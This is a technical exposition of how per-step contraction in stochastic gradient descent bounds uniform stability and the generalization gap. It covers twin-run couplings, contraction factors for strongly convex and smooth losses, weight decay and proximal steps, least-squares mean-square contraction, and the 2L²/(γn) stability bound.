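# How contraction makes stochastic gradient descent forget early examples, and what this guarantees about generalization

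## Stability and the generalization gap

Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) is the standard way to fit a machine-learning model's adjustable numbers, called parameters, to data. At each step, SGD takes one training example or a small batch, computes which direction to move the parameters to lower the model's error there, and moves them slightly in that direction. Over many steps, the error on the training data falls, sometimes to zero. The error on new data may not fall with it, since a model with enough parameters can memorize its training examples and do badly on everything else.

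One family of guarantees against this assumes that each SGD step is a contraction, which means that it brings any two settings of the parameters closer together. Later steps then shrink the effect of an early example on the parameters, and the final model depends only weakly on any one example. A model that depends only weakly on each example cannot, on average, do much better on its training data than on new data. This last result is older than the work on SGD and does not require contraction, and the rest of the argument depends on it.

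### Risk, gap and update

Let S = (z₁, …, zₙ) be a sample of n examples drawn independently from an unknown distribution. The loss f(w; z) measures how badly the model with parameters w does on the example z. The population risk R(w) = E f(w; z) is the average loss over new draws from the distribution, and the empirical risk R̂(w) = (1/n) Σᵢ f(w; zᵢ) is the average loss over the sample. Only the empirical risk can be computed. The generalization gap of a trained model is R(w) − R̂(w).

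If the parameters are fixed before anyone sees the data, the generalization gap is sampling noise with mean zero. Training biases the gap because the same examples are used to choose w and to evaluate it. For example, suppose the model is a single number w that predicts z, where z is between 0 and 1 and the loss is ½(w − z)². The sample mean fits the sample best, and its expected gap is σ²/n, where σ² is the variance of z.

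With step size α, SGD on a single example is

w ← w − α∇f(w; zᵢ),

where the gradient ∇f is the vector of slopes of the loss in each parameter and points in the direction of steepest increase. On a mini-batch of b examples, the average of their b gradients takes the place of the single one. Lei, Sun and Liu (2023), in *Stability and Generalization for Minibatch SGD and Local SGD*, draw the b examples independently, so one example can turn up twice in the same batch, and even a batch of size n does not reproduce a step of ordinary gradient descent on the whole sample.

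SGD can pick its examples in several ways. Random sampling draws each one afresh from all n. Shuffling puts the data in random order and runs through it, one full pass being an epoch, with either a new shuffle each time or one shuffle reused throughout. *How Good is SGD with Random Shuffling?* (2019) compares these schemes. Theorists have mostly assumed random sampling, but shuffling is much more common in practice (*Tighter Lower Bounds for Shuffling SGD*, 2023). A shuffled epoch uses each example exactly once, whereas n random draws miss a given example about 37% of the time. This difference matters fairly little for what follows. Hardt, Recht and Singer (2016), in *Train faster, generalize better*, the main source for the argument, prove their results for both schemes, and *Fine-Grained Analysis of Stability and Generalization for Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2020) extends its stability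 bounds to a fresh permutation in every epoch.

### Why stability bounds the gap

Write A(S) for the parameters that a learning algorithm A returns on the sample S. The algorithm is ε-uniformly stable if, for all data sets S and S′ that differ in one example and for every point z,

E[f(A(S); z) − f(A(S′); z)] ≤ ε,

where the expectation runs over the algorithm's own random choices. The smallest such ε is its uniform stability. This is the version of Hardt and colleagues, who needed one that covers randomized algorithms. Bousquet and Elisseeff (2002), in *Stability and Generalization*, had introduced the notion for deterministic algorithms, and they removed an example where Hardt and colleagues replace one. The change is harmless, since replacing an example costs at most twice as much as removing it.

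The definition is appealing because it concerns only what the algorithm returns. Older bounds depend on how rich the whole class of possible models is, which makes them uninformative for some methods. Bousquet and Elisseeff give the example of the nearest-neighbour rule, which classifies a point using the few training examples closest to it. Its class of possible classifiers has infinite Vapnik–Chervonenkis dimension, the usual measure of richness, yet the rule is very stable because distant examples do not affect the answer.

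The proof that stability bounds the gap takes a few lines. For each i, draw a fresh example z′ᵢ and let S⁽ⁱ⁾ be the sample S with zᵢ replaced by z′ᵢ. Since z′ᵢ is new to the model trained on S,

E R(A(S)) = (1/n) Σᵢ E f(A(S); z′ᵢ).

The expected training loss is (1/n) Σᵢ E f(A(S); zᵢ). Now zᵢ and z′ᵢ come independently from the same distribution, so exchanging their names leaves every expectation as it was, and the exchange turns S into S⁽ⁱ⁾:

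E R̂(A(S)) = (1/n) Σᵢ E f(A(S⁽ⁱ⁾); z′ᵢ).

Subtracting gives

E[R(A(S)) − R̂(A(S))] = (1/n) Σᵢ E[f(A(S); z′ᵢ) − f(A(S⁽ⁱ⁾); z′ᵢ)].

Each term on the right compares two models at the same point, and the models' training sets differ in one example. The term is at most ε by definition, and at least −ε because the two data sets can be swapped. The expected gap therefore lies between −ε and ε.

Every step before the last is an equality, so all the slack in the bound comes from replacing an average by a worst case, and it can be large. In the guessing example, the loss changes most when one entry in a sample of all ones is changed to zero and the loss is evaluated at z = 0. That change is just under 1/n, which is therefore the uniform stability. If z is in fact 1 with probability 1% and otherwise 0, then σ² is about 0.01 and the true expected gap is a hundred times smaller. Kuzborskij and Lampert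 (2018), in *Data-Dependent Stability of Stochastic Gradient Descent*, object to uniform stability because it ignores the distribution of the data. They use on-average stability, which averages over the sample and the replacement example and still bounds the expected gap. *A Function-Space Stability Boundary for Generalization in Interpolating Learning Systems* (2026) takes an intermediate approach, letting ε vary with the sample and using its average as the bound.

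Uniform stability remains in use despite such objections mainly because it is convenient. It holds for any distribution, and one can prove it by following the algorithm step by step on an arbitrary pair of data sets. The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) calls the condition deliberately stringent and says it may be too strong for large non-convex models, such as neural networks.

The bound is also a bound in expectation only. It limits the gap averaged over all samples one might have drawn, and in such an average a large positive gap on one sample can cancel a large negative gap on another. To say something about the single sample at hand takes more work. For a loss between 0 and M, the classical result of Bousquet and Elisseeff holds with probability at least 1 − p and has two terms, of order

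ε√(n log(1/p)) + M√(log(1/p)/n).

The second term is ordinary sampling noise, and the factor √n in the first is the problem. Feldman and Vondrák (2018, 2019) and then Bousquet and colleagues (2020) reduced the stability term to order ε log n log(1/p). *Algorithmic Stability I* (Nguyen-Cung and Nguyen, 2026) removes the log n and shows that no further improvement is possible in the worst case. With n = 10,000, ε = 0.01, M = 1 and p = 0.01, and ignoring constant factors, the classical stability term is about 2.1, which is useless for a loss that never exceeds 1. The 2020 term is about 0.42 and the new one about 0.05. These figures are for deterministic algorithms. For randomized algorithms such as SGD, Nguyen-Cung and Nguyen assume a mean-square form of stability and bound, with high probability over the sample, the root mean square of the gap over the algorithm's random choices.

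### Twin runs

Since we can't try all pairs of data sets, we study the uniform stability of SGD by fixing an arbitrary pair, S and S′, that differ in one example. We run SGD on both from the same starting parameters and with the same random choices, so that at every step the two runs pick the same position in their respective data sets. We call these the twin runs.

The two runs can share their random choices because the definition of uniform stability compares two expectations, each of which depends on one run alone. Any way of tying the runs together, called a coupling, leaves both expectations unchanged, so we can choose whichever coupling makes the comparison easiest. *Uniform Stability and Generalization Error of GD and SGD on Fixed-Point Parameters* (Shin and Park, 2026) also uses shared indices for its upper bounds.

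Let δₜ = ‖wₜ − w′ₜ‖ be the distance between the twin runs after t steps, and suppose that the gradient of the loss is never longer than L. Moving in a straight line from w′ to w then changes the loss by at most L per unit of distance, so

|f(w; z) − f(w′; z)| ≤ L‖w − w′‖

whatever the point z. Applied to the final parameters of the twin runs, and combined with the proof above, this yields the chain

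size of the expected gap ≤ uniform stability ≤ L × (expected distance between the twin runs after T steps).

The generalization gap is now bounded by the distance between the parameters of two training runs. This bound can be loose because models with distant parameters can make identical predictions. For example, reordering a neural network's hidden units can move its parameters far from their original values without changing its predictions, yet the bound still includes that full distance. A large distance between the runs therefore doesn't show whether the gap is large or small, although a small distance does limit the gap.

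### Convex, smooth and Lipschitz losses

How the distance changes depends on the shape of the loss as a function of w. Four conditions on this shape recur. Garrigos and Gower (2023), in *Handbook of Convergence Theorems for (Stochastic) Gradient Methods*, state the first three both as inequalities that hold for all parameter vectors u and v and as bounds on curvature. Curvature means the second derivative or, with many parameters, the eigenvalues of the matrix of second derivatives.

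- A loss is convex if f(u) ≥ f(v) + ⟨∇f(v), u − v⟩. The graph never dips below its tangents, and the curvature is nowhere negative.
- It is γ-strongly convex, for some γ > 0, if the same inequality holds with (γ/2)‖u − v‖² added on the right. The curvature is at least γ in every direction.
- It is β-smooth if ‖∇f(u) − ∇f(v)‖ ≤ β‖u − v‖. The gradient changes at a limited rate, and the curvature lies between −β and β. A loss that is both smooth and strongly convex must have γ ≤ β.
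- It is L-Lipschitz if |f(u) − f(v)| ≤ L‖u − v‖, which for a differentiable loss is the same as a gradient no longer than L. This is the condition that the twin runs needed.

With a single parameter w, some familiar functions come out as follows.

| Loss | Convex | Strongly convex | Smooth | Lipschitz on the whole line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ½w² (squared loss) | yes | γ = 1 | β = 1 | no |
| log(1 + e^(−w)) (logistic loss) | yes | no | β = ¼ | L = 1 |
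| max(0, 1 − w) (hinge loss) | yes | no | no | L = 1 |
| log(1 + e^(−w)) + 0.05w² | yes | γ = 0.1 | β = 0.35 | no |
| 1 + cos w | no | no | β = 1 | L = 1 |

The logistic loss is not strongly convex because its curvature approaches zero for large w. The hinge loss has a kink at w = 1, where its slope jumps from −1 to 0. The fourth row shows the usual remedy for missing strong convexity, which is to add a multiple of the squared length of the parameters to the loss. This is called ridge or Tikhonov regularization.

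No row has both strong convexity and a Lipschitz constant, because the two cannot both hold. If the curvature is at least γ everywhere, the slope at distance r from the minimum is at least γr, which exceeds any fixed L once r is large enough. *Unified Analysis of Decentralized Gradient Descent* (2025) calls it a common misconception that the two are compatible and lists published analyses that rely on it. *SGD and Hogwild! Convergence Without the Bounded Gradients Assumption* (2018) makes the same criticism of the classical theory of SGD.

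Hardt and colleagues get round the conflict by keeping the parameters inside a bounded convex set Ω. Whenever an update lands outside, the algorithm moves the parameters to the nearest point of Ω:

w ← Π(w − α∇f(w; zᵢ)),

where Π denotes this projection. If Ω is a ball around the origin, projecting only means scaling the vector back to the ball's radius. Projection onto a convex set never increases the distance between two points, so it cannot drive the twin runs apart, and L now need only bound the gradients inside Ω.

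The set can also be large enough to contain the solution. Suppose we add (γ/2)‖w‖² to a non-negative convex loss that is at most 1 at w = 0. The regularized empirical risk is then at most 1 at the origin, and so also at its minimizer w*. Because the loss is non-negative, (γ/2)‖w*‖² ≤ 1, so w* lies within √(2/γ) of the origin. With γ = 0.01, this radius is about 14. How large L becomes on such a ball depends on the loss. For the one-dimensional logistic loss, the slope is at most 1, and the penalty adds at most γ√(2/γ) = √(2γ), or about 0.14 here. With a squared loss, the slope itself grows with the radius, so weaker regularization means a bigger ball and a bigger L. L and γ should therefore not be read as independent constants when they appear together in a bound.

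The distance between the twin runs starts at zero and stays there until SGD first picks the example in which the data sets differ. Under random sampling, each step picks this example with probability 1/n. When it does, the runs follow different gradients, each of length at most L, so the distance can grow by up to 2αL. At every other step, both runs use the same example from slightly different positions, and if the loss curves upwards enough, the step brings them closer together. In the guessing example, where the update is w ← (1 − α)w + αz, it multiplies their distance by 1 − α. Later steps therefore shrink any increase in the distance, and increases from early in training have the most time to shrink.

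## How much one SGD step shrinks the distance between two runs

In the guessing example, every step on a shared example multiplies the distance between the twin runs by 1 − α, because the loss has one parameter and the same curvature everywhere. With many parameters, how much the distance shrinks depends on the direction in which the runs differ. The contraction factor is the worst case over all directions and all pairs of positions, and α, γ and β are enough to bound it.

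### Quadratic losses

Suppose that the loss on the shared example is f(w) = ½wᵀHw − cᵀw, where H is a symmetric matrix with smallest eigenvalue γ and largest eigenvalue β. Its gradient is Hw − c, so a step takes w to (I − αH)w + αc. When both runs take this step, the term αc cancels from their difference d = w − w′, and

d ← (I − αH)d.

Along an eigenvector of H with eigenvalue λ, the step multiplies the difference by 1 − αλ. A negative multiplier means that the runs overshoot and swap sides. Since |1 − αλ| is largest at one end of the range of eigenvalues, the contraction factor is

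max(|1 − αγ|, |1 − αβ|).

With small steps the flattest direction sets the factor, and with large steps the steepest one does. The two balance at α = 2/(β+γ), where the factor takes its smallest possible value, (β−γ)/(β+γ). For γ = 0.1 and β = 1:

| Step size α | Flattest direction | Steepest direction | Contraction factor | Half-life (steps) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.95 | 13.5 |
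| 1 | 0.90 | 0 | 0.90 | 6.6 |
| 1.82 | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0.82 | 3.5 |
| 2 | 0.80 | 1 | 1 | none |
| 2.1 | 0.79 | 1.10 | 1.10 | none, the distance can grow |

The half-life is the number of steps in which the distance falls by half, which is log 2 divided by −log of the per-step contraction factor. The memory length is the number of steps in which the distance falls by a factor of e, and it is close to 1/(αγ) when αγ is small. At α = 0.5, the approximation gives 20 steps and the exact value is 19.5. After 100 steps at this α, 0.6% of the original distance is left.

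These memories are short because the example is easy. With α = 0.1 and γ = 0.001, the memory length is 10,000 steps. Tuning the step size has a limited effect because the best possible contraction factor depends on the ratio β/γ. If the steepest direction is 10,000 times as curved as the flattest, the half-life is about 3,500 steps even at the best α.

### Strongly convex losses in general

For most losses, the curvature varies with w. Let g = ∇f(w) − ∇f(w′) be the difference between the two gradients, so that a step takes d to d − αg. If the loss has second derivatives, g equals H̄d, where H̄ is the matrix of second derivatives averaged along the straight line from w′ to w. The eigenvalues of H̄ also lie between γ and β, so the formula for quadratic losses still bounds the factor by which a step multiplies the distance. *On the Iteration Complexity of Hypergradient Computation* (2020) gives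 this bound as max(1 − αγ, αβ − 1) for α below 2/β. *Privacy Amplification by Iteration* (2018) uses the same approach for convex losses. Its printed proof evaluates the second derivatives at a single point on the line, but when the gradient has several components, there may be no point at which they map d to g. Using the average along the line fixes the proof.

Some smooth losses have no second derivative in places. The Huber loss, for instance, is quadratic near zero and linear further out, and its curvature jumps where the two pieces meet. An argument that covers these as well starts from

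‖d − αg‖² = ‖d‖² − 2α⟨g, d⟩ + α²‖g‖².

Strong convexity gives ⟨g, d⟩ ≥ γ‖d‖², and smoothness gives ‖g‖ ≤ β‖d‖. Using these bounds separately gives a squared factor of 1 − 2αγ + α²β², which is below 1 only for α < 2γ/β². With γ = 0.1 and β = 1, this puts the limit on α at 0.2, although the true limit is 2. The result for strongly convex losses in *Uniform-in-Time Wasserstein Stability Bounds for (Noisy) Stochastic Gradient Descent* (Zhu, Gürbüzbalaban and colleagues, 2023) is loose in a similar way. It requires a step size below γ/β² and has the factor 1 − αγ/2.

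The separate estimates are too pessimistic because they allow for a g that is long and yet nearly at right angles to d. For the gradients of a convex function this combination can't occur. To use that fact, subtract the curvature that strong convexity guarantees. The function φ(w) = f(w) − (γ/2)‖w‖² is still convex, and it is (β−γ)-smooth. Any convex and B-smooth function has gradient differences h that satisfy ⟨h, d⟩ ≥ ‖h‖²/B, a property with the name co-coercivity. Putting h = g − γd and B = β − γ and rearranging gives the combined inequality

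⟨g, d⟩ ≥ (βγ/(β+γ))‖d‖² + (1/(β+γ))‖g‖².

The squared distance after the step is therefore at most

(1 − 2αβγ/(β+γ))‖d‖² − α(2/(β+γ) − α)‖g‖².

An appendix to *RandProx* (2022) finishes the derivation in two cases. For α up to 2/(β+γ), the second term reduces the distance, and it does so least when ‖g‖ = γ‖d‖, the smallest value strong convexity allows. The expression then equals (1 − αγ)²‖d‖². For larger α, the second term increases the distance, and the worst case is ‖g‖ = β‖d‖, which gives (αβ − 1)²‖d‖². So for every γ-strongly convex and β-smooth loss, a step multiplies the distance by at most max(1 − αγ, αβ − 1). Quadratics attain this factor, so no smaller one holds without further assumptions.

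*Projected Push-Pull For Distributed Constrained Optimization Over Time-Varying Directed Graphs (extended version)* (2023) gives a shorter proof of the first case. A β-smooth loss is also β′-smooth for any larger β′, so we can replace β with β′ = 2/α − γ. The second term then vanishes, and the first becomes (1 − αγ)²‖d‖².

Hardt and colleagues stop sooner. They drop the second term, which leaves the factor √(1 − 2αβγ/(β+γ)), and then replace the root by the simpler and larger

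1 − αβγ/(β+γ),

which is the factor printed in their Lemma 3.7. The version with the root remains in circulation, for example in *Stabilizing Deep Reconstruction Operators with Contractive Anchoring* (2026). With γ = 0.1, β = 1 and α = 1, the printed factor is 0.909, the root is 0.905 and the sharp value is 0.900. The difference is small whenever β is much larger than γ. It is greatest when the two are equal: the printed factor is then 1 − αγ/2, and it makes the memory look about twice as long as it is.

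The discrepancy affects the proof of their Theorem 3.9, the stability bound for strongly convex losses with a constant step size. The proof uses the factor 1 − αγ and presents it as a simplification of Lemma 3.7, but it does not follow from that lemma, whose factor is always larger. With the lemma's printed factor, the theorem's bound would be 1 + γ/β times as large, which is at most double. The theorem is still correct as stated, because the factor 1 − αγ holds whenever α ≤ 2/(β+γ). The theorem assumes α ≤ 1/β, which is never more than 2/(β+γ).

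### Weaker assumptions and shrinking steps

If the loss is convex but not strongly convex, γ = 0 in the combined inequality, and the squared distance after a step is at most ‖d‖² − α(2/β − α)‖g‖². The step is therefore non-expansive for α up to 2/β. The runs move closer whenever their gradients differ and α is below 2/β, but there is no guaranteed minimum decrease. For example, the logistic loss log(1 + e^(−w)) has curvature of about 0.00005 at w = 10, and two runs near that point would need tens of thousands of steps with α = 1 to halve their distance.

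If the loss is β-smooth but not necessarily convex, one step multiplies the distance by at most 1 + αβ, by the triangle inequality. The distance grows by this factor where the loss has curvature −β. For example, near the maximum of 1 + cos w at w = 0, where the curvature is −1, a step with α = 0.5 multiplies a small distance by 1.5.

| Loss on the shared example | Step size | Contraction factor |
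|---|---|---|
| β-smooth | any | 1 + αβ |
| convex, β-smooth | up to 2/β | 1 |
| γ-strongly convex, β-smooth | up to 2/(β+γ) | 1 − αγ |
| γ-strongly convex, β-smooth | from 2/(β+γ) to 2/β | αβ − 1 |

The same factors hold when both runs use the same mini-batch, because if every loss in the batch has one of these properties, their average has it too.

If the step size changes during training, so does the factor, and the forgetting need not be geometric. Hardt and colleagues also treat the schedule αₜ = 1/(γt), for which the factor at step t is 1 − 1/t once t is large enough. The product of these factors from step s + 1 to step T is exactly s/T, so halving a difference takes as many steps as training has already run. For example, a difference present at step 1,000 halves by step 2,000 and halves again by step 4,000.

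### Weight decay, projection and proximal steps

Weight decay shrinks the parameters a little at every step:

w ← (1 − αρ)w − α∇f(w),

where ρ is the decay rate. In plain SGD this is identical to a gradient step on f(w) + (ρ/2)‖w‖², the ridge-regularized loss. (For the optimizers common in large models, the two differ.) It adds ρ to the curvature in every direction. A convex loss thus becomes ρ-strongly convex, and the factor falls from 1 to 1 − αρ, provided that α is at most 2/(β+2ρ). The upper limit on α comes down because the steepest direction has become steeper too.

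A non-convex loss needs much stronger weight decay to guarantee contraction. Its curvature may be as low as −β, and weight decay raises this only to ρ − β. Lemma 4.2 of Hardt and colleagues gives the factor 1 + α(β − ρ), which is valid for αρ ≤ 1 and is below 1 only when ρ exceeds β. For 1 + cos w, β = 1, so the decay rate must be above 1. At such a rate the regularized loss has positive curvature everywhere, so it is strongly convex. If we know only that the loss is smooth, weight decay therefore guarantees contraction only when it is strong enough to remove the non-convexity. At the usual small rates, the distance between the two runs can still grow, but slightly more slowly.

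Projection onto a convex set never increases distances, so adding a projection to a gradient step cannot make its contraction factor worse. The projection may bring the runs closer, for example by sending two points outside the ball to the same point on its surface, but this is not guaranteed to happen.

Projection is a special case of a proximal step. Given a convex function h, the proximal step moves w to the point v that minimizes ½‖w − v‖² + αh(v). The first term keeps v near w, and the second favors a small h(v). The step's factor is at most 1 for any convex h, and at most 1/(1 + αρ) if h is ρ-strongly convex. To prove the second bound, let p and p′ be the points that the step reaches from w and w′. Because p is a minimizer, (w − p)/α is a gradient of h at p (or a subgradient, if h has kinks), and the same holds for w′ and p′. Strong convexity then gives ⟨p − p′, (w − p) − (w′ − p′)⟩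 ≥ αρ‖p − p′‖². Hence ⟨p − p′, w − w′⟩ ≥ (1 + αρ)‖p − p′‖². The left side is at most ‖p − p′‖ · ‖w − w′‖, so ‖p − p′‖ ≤ ‖w − w′‖/(1 + αρ).

With h(w) = ½‖w‖², the proximal step divides w by 1 + α. This is an implicit form of weight decay, and unlike the explicit form, it contracts at every step size. Hardt and colleagues attribute the factor 1/(1 + α) to the Euclidean norm, but they must mean half its square. The proximal step for the norm itself shortens every vector longer than α by α, so two such vectors that point in the same direction stay the same distance apart.

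They model dropout as setting some coordinates of the gradient to zero, show that this makes the update shorter on average, and conclude that it improves all their bounds. But a shorter update can have a worse contraction factor. For example, suppose two runs differ by (0, 1) and both take a step with α = 0.5 on the same example, whose loss is the strongly convex function ½w₁² + 0.9w₁w₂ + ½w₂². A full step changes the difference to (−0.45, 0.5), which has length 0.67. If dropout removes the second coordinate of the gradient in both runs, the new difference is (−0.45, 1), which has length 1.10, so the runs move apart.

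### Least squares and contraction on average

So far we have assumed that the loss on each shared example is strongly convex. This assumption fails for linear regression, where the loss on an input x with label y is ½(xᵀw − y)². A step multiplies the difference d between the runs by I − αxxᵀ. This shrinks the component of d along x but leaves every component at right angles to x unchanged, because the loss is flat in those directions. With two or more parameters, therefore, no single step can have a factor below 1. *Stability of SGD* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) gives linear regression as an example that the strongly convex theory does not cover.

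The Kaczmarz algorithm of 1937, an early method for solving linear equations, is the extreme case. Its step size, 1/‖x‖², moves w to the nearest point that solves the chosen equation. This removes the component along x from the difference between two runs and leaves the rest unchanged, so contraction in every direction requires varied inputs.

A ridge penalty would restore strong convexity, at the price of a bias in the solution. The alternative is to require strong convexity only of the average loss. *A Modern Theory of Cross-Validation through the Lens of Stability* (2025) mentions both options. For least squares the second works as follows. Let C = E[xxᵀ] be the covariance matrix of the inputs (for inputs with mean zero), let μ be its smallest eigenvalue, and suppose that no input is longer than R. Under random sampling, the next example is independent of the current difference d, so we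 can average over x with d held fixed:

E‖(I − αxxᵀ)d‖² = ‖d‖² − 2αE(xᵀd)² + α²E[‖x‖²(xᵀd)²].

Since ‖x‖² ≤ R² and E(xᵀd)² = dᵀCd, the right side is at most ‖d‖² − α(2 − αR²)dᵀCd. For α below 2/R², and because dᵀCd ≥ μ‖d‖², this gives

E‖(I − αxxᵀ)d‖² ≤ [1 − αμ(2 − αR²)]‖d‖².

This is contraction in mean square. The bracket multiplies the squared distance, so its square root, about 1 − αμ for small α, serves as the contraction factor. The bracket is smallest at α = 1/R², where it equals 1 − μ/R².

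As a check, let x be (1, 0) or (0, 1) with equal probability. Then μ = ½ and R = 1, and for α = 0.5 the bracket is 1 − 0.25 × 1.5 = 0.625. A direct calculation gives the same factor. Each coordinate of d halves with probability ½ and otherwise stays the same, so its mean square is multiplied by (0.25 + 1)/2 = 0.625.

The example also shows that the average difference between runs can be much larger than the typical difference. Suppose that the runs differ by 1 in the first coordinate. After 20 steps, the root mean square of the difference is 0.625¹⁰, or about 0.009. In a typical run, SGD has drawn the first input ten times, and the difference is 0.5¹⁰, or about 0.001. The root mean square is about nine times the typical value because a few runs rarely draw the first input and so forget much more slowly. We can therefore infer little about any one of these runs from a bound on the average.

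The calculation carries over to other convex losses. If each loss is convex and β-smooth, and their average is γ-strongly convex, then co-coercivity gives the mean-square factor 1 − αγ(2 − αβ). The least-squares formula is the case β = R² and γ = μ. If the individual losses may be nonconvex, the factor is again 1 − 2αγ + α²β², and the limit on the step size is much lower. *Fine-Grained Analysis of Stability and Generalization for Stochastic Gradient Descent* studies this last setting, with step sizes that decrease like 1/t.

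Even for least squares, contraction on average over examples requires a step size small enough for the noise as well as the curvature. Défossez and Bach (2014), in *Constant Step Size Least-Mean-Square*, track the whole matrix E[ddᵀ] from step to step and find the largest α for which their argument gives contraction. It is never more than 2 divided by the sum of the eigenvalues of C, whereas the limit for gradient descent on the full data set is 2 divided by the largest eigenvalue. In many dimensions the two limits are far apart. For inputs spread evenly over a sphere with C = I in d dimensions, the exact condition in *Exact Tail Laws for Nonlinear SGD with Infinite-Variance Gradients* (2026) reduces to α < 2/d. In 100 dimensions this limit is 0.02, a hundredth of the limit for full gradient descent. At the best step size, 1/d, the squared distance shrinks by the factor 1 − 1/d per step,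 about what one would expect when each example acts on one direction out of d.

The result depends on whether we average before or after taking the worst direction. For quadratic losses, Zhu and colleagues assume that the norm of the random matrix I − α(average of xxᵀ over the batch), which is the worst-case factor of a single step, has a mean below 1. They call the conditions for this mild. But a batch with fewer inputs than there are dimensions doesn't shrink the distance in some direction, so its worst-case factor is at least 1, and so is the mean. The two-input example with batches of one therefore violates their assumption, even though it contracts in mean square with a factor of 0.625. Only the mean-square argument is useful for models with more parameters than examples in a batch.

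That argument requires each example to be drawn independently. Under shuffling, the examples left in an epoch depend on those already used, so we cannot average over one step at a time. Forgetting can still be faster with shuffling. In the two-input example, a shuffled epoch of two steps halves both coordinates, and therefore the distance, while two independent draws multiply the root-mean-square distance by 0.625.

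### Memory differs by direction

The smallest eigenvalue describes only the slowest direction. In least squares, the average difference evolves as (I − αC)ᵗd, so its component along an eigenvector of C with eigenvalue λ shrinks by 1 − αλ per step and has a memory length of about 1/(αλ). With α = 0.5:

| Eigenvalue λ | Factor per step | Memory length (steps) | Left after 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
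| 1 | 0.5 | 2 | practically nothing |
| 0.1 | 0.95 | 20 | 0.6% |
| 0.01 | 0.995 | 200 | 61% |
| 0.001 | 0.9995 | 2,000 | 95% |

Zhang and colleagues construct quadratic losses for which this happens exactly. They place the difference between the two versions of the replaced example along one eigenvector, so each step multiplies the distance between the twin runs by 1 − αλ, apart from anything new that the example adds. How long an example's effect lasts therefore depends on the direction in which it pushes the parameters.

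The inputs vary little in directions with small eigenvalues, so SGD both learns and forgets slowly in those directions. *Benign Overfitting of Constant-Stepsize SGD for Linear Regression* (2021) bounds the variance that noisy labels cause in the parameters by a multiple of I − (I − αC)ᵗ. In the last row of the table, this bound has reached only 5% of its final level after 100 steps, while in the first row it reaches its final level almost immediately.

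An eigenvalue of zero does not prevent contraction if its direction is orthogonal to every input. Each update is a multiple of an input, so two runs with the same starting point never differ in that direction. *Fine-Grained Analysis of Stability and Generalization for Stochastic Gradient Descent* can therefore replace μ with the smallest positive eigenvalue of the sample covariance.

Rare directions are more troublesome. If only one input x out of n has a component in some direction, and x lies entirely along it, the eigenvalue there is ‖x‖²/n and the memory length is n/(α‖x‖²) steps. With α‖x‖² = 0.1, this is ten epochs. If x is also the example in which the twin data sets differ, no shared example shrinks the difference between the runs in that direction. With such a direction, the smallest positive eigenvalue μ is of order 1/n, so a stability bound proportional to 1/(nμ) no longer improves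 with more data.

Zhang and colleagues avoid the problem by assuming that the inputs are well spread across all directions. For spherical Gaussian inputs with n at least twice the dimension, they obtain an average-case stability bound of order 1/n with a ridge penalty as small as order 1/n⁴. But the theorem also requires a step size no larger than a multiple of the penalty. With n = 1,000 and the smallest penalty, the penalty and the step size are both of order 10⁻¹², so SGD would need an impractical number of steps to learn or to forget.

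Averaging the parameters over the whole run also slows forgetting. *Non-strongly-convex smooth stochastic approximation with convergence rate O(1/n)* (2013) notes that the last iterate of constant-step least squares forgets its starting point exponentially fast if the problem is strongly convex. The average of T iterates, however, still gives each early one weight 1/T. Défossez and Bach find that the starting point's contribution to the squared error of the average falls only as 1/(αT)².

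Two runs can differ in their parameters for a long time without differing much in their predictions. If the parameters differ by one unit along an eigenvector with eigenvalue λ, the squared difference in predictions is λ on average, so the directions that SGD forgets most slowly also affect the predictions least. For full gradient descent with small steps, this squared difference shrinks to about λ(1 − αλ)²ᵀ after T steps, which is at most roughly 0.18/(αT) for any λ. It was not known whether the last iterate of SGD has a similar guarantee until Dereziński and Dong (2026), in *How AI settled the complexity of the oldest SGD algorithm*, published a proof that Gemini and ChatGPT models had found between them. For regression without label noise and step size 1/R², they show that a run starting at zero has an expected prediction error of at most 3R²‖w*‖²/(T+1), where w* is the exact solution.

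Their result applies directly to the difference between two runs that share their examples. The labels cancel when one run is subtracted from the other, so the difference follows the same recursion as the error in the noiseless problem. If the runs start a distance δ apart, the expected squared difference between their predictions on a random training input is at most 6R²δ²/(T+1) after T shared steps. This bound does not depend on the smallest eigenvalue, so the predictions converge even when the memory length in the parameters is far longer than the training run, but at the rate 1/T instead of geometrically.

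## How shrinking distances bound the generalization gap

One step on a shared example multiplies the distance between the twin runs by at most 1 − αγ. To bound the distance after a whole training run, we also need to know how much each step on the differing example adds and how much of that addition remains at the end. Hardt and colleagues calculate this in Theorem 3.9 for projected SGD with a constant step size α ≤ 1/β, where every loss is γ-strongly convex and β-smooth and every gradient in Ω has norm at most L.

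### Adding up the steps

Suppose SGD draws the differing example, which is z in one data set and z′ in the other. If the second run also used z, the distance would shrink to at most (1 − αγ)δ. Using z′ instead moves the end of its step by α‖∇f(w′; z) − ∇f(w′; z′)‖, which is at most 2αL. Projecting onto Ω can only bring the runs closer. So at every step

δₜ ≤ (1 − αγ)δₜ₋₁ + 2αL · 1ₜ,

where 1ₜ is 1 if SGD draws the differing example at step t and 0 otherwise. The draw has probability 1/n, and therefore

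E δₜ ≤ (1 − αγ) E δₜ₋₁ + 2αL/n.

The same inequality holds for randomly shuffled data, because the differing example is equally likely to be at any position. It also holds for mini-batches of b examples, because the differing example appears b/n times per batch on average but carries only 1/b of the weight each time.

The runs start together, so δ₀ = 0, and applying the inequality T times gives

E δ_T ≤ Σₜ (2αL/n)(1 − αγ)^(T−t), with t running from 1 to T.

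Each term belongs to one past step. The first factor is the expected distance that the step added, and the second is the share of it that survives the T − t steps since. This is a geometric series, and its sum is

(2L/(γn)) · [1 − (1 − αγ)^T] ≤ 2L/(γn).

Multiplying by L turns the distance into a difference in loss, so the uniform stability is at most 2L²/(γn) for any number of steps.

For L = 1, γ = 0.1, n = 10,000 and α = 0.5, the terms are as follows.

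| Steps before the end | Contribution to the expected distance |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0001 |
| 20 | 0.00004 |
| 100 | 0.0000006 |
| 1,000 | 5 × 10⁻²⁷ |

They add up to 0.002. If training lasts a million steps, the last 90 of them account for 99% of this.

The bound does not depend on the step size α. Halving α halves what each draw of the differing example adds, but doubles the memory length, so twice as many past steps still count. Full gradient descent obeys the same recursion, and Klochkov and Zhivotovskiy (2021) note in *Stability and Deviation Optimal Risk Bounds with Convergence Rate O(1/n)* that with α = 1/β the bound 2L²/(γn) holds for it after any number of steps. As T grows, each run approaches the minimizer of its own empirical risk, and the distance between those two minimizers depends on the data and the loss, not on the step size.

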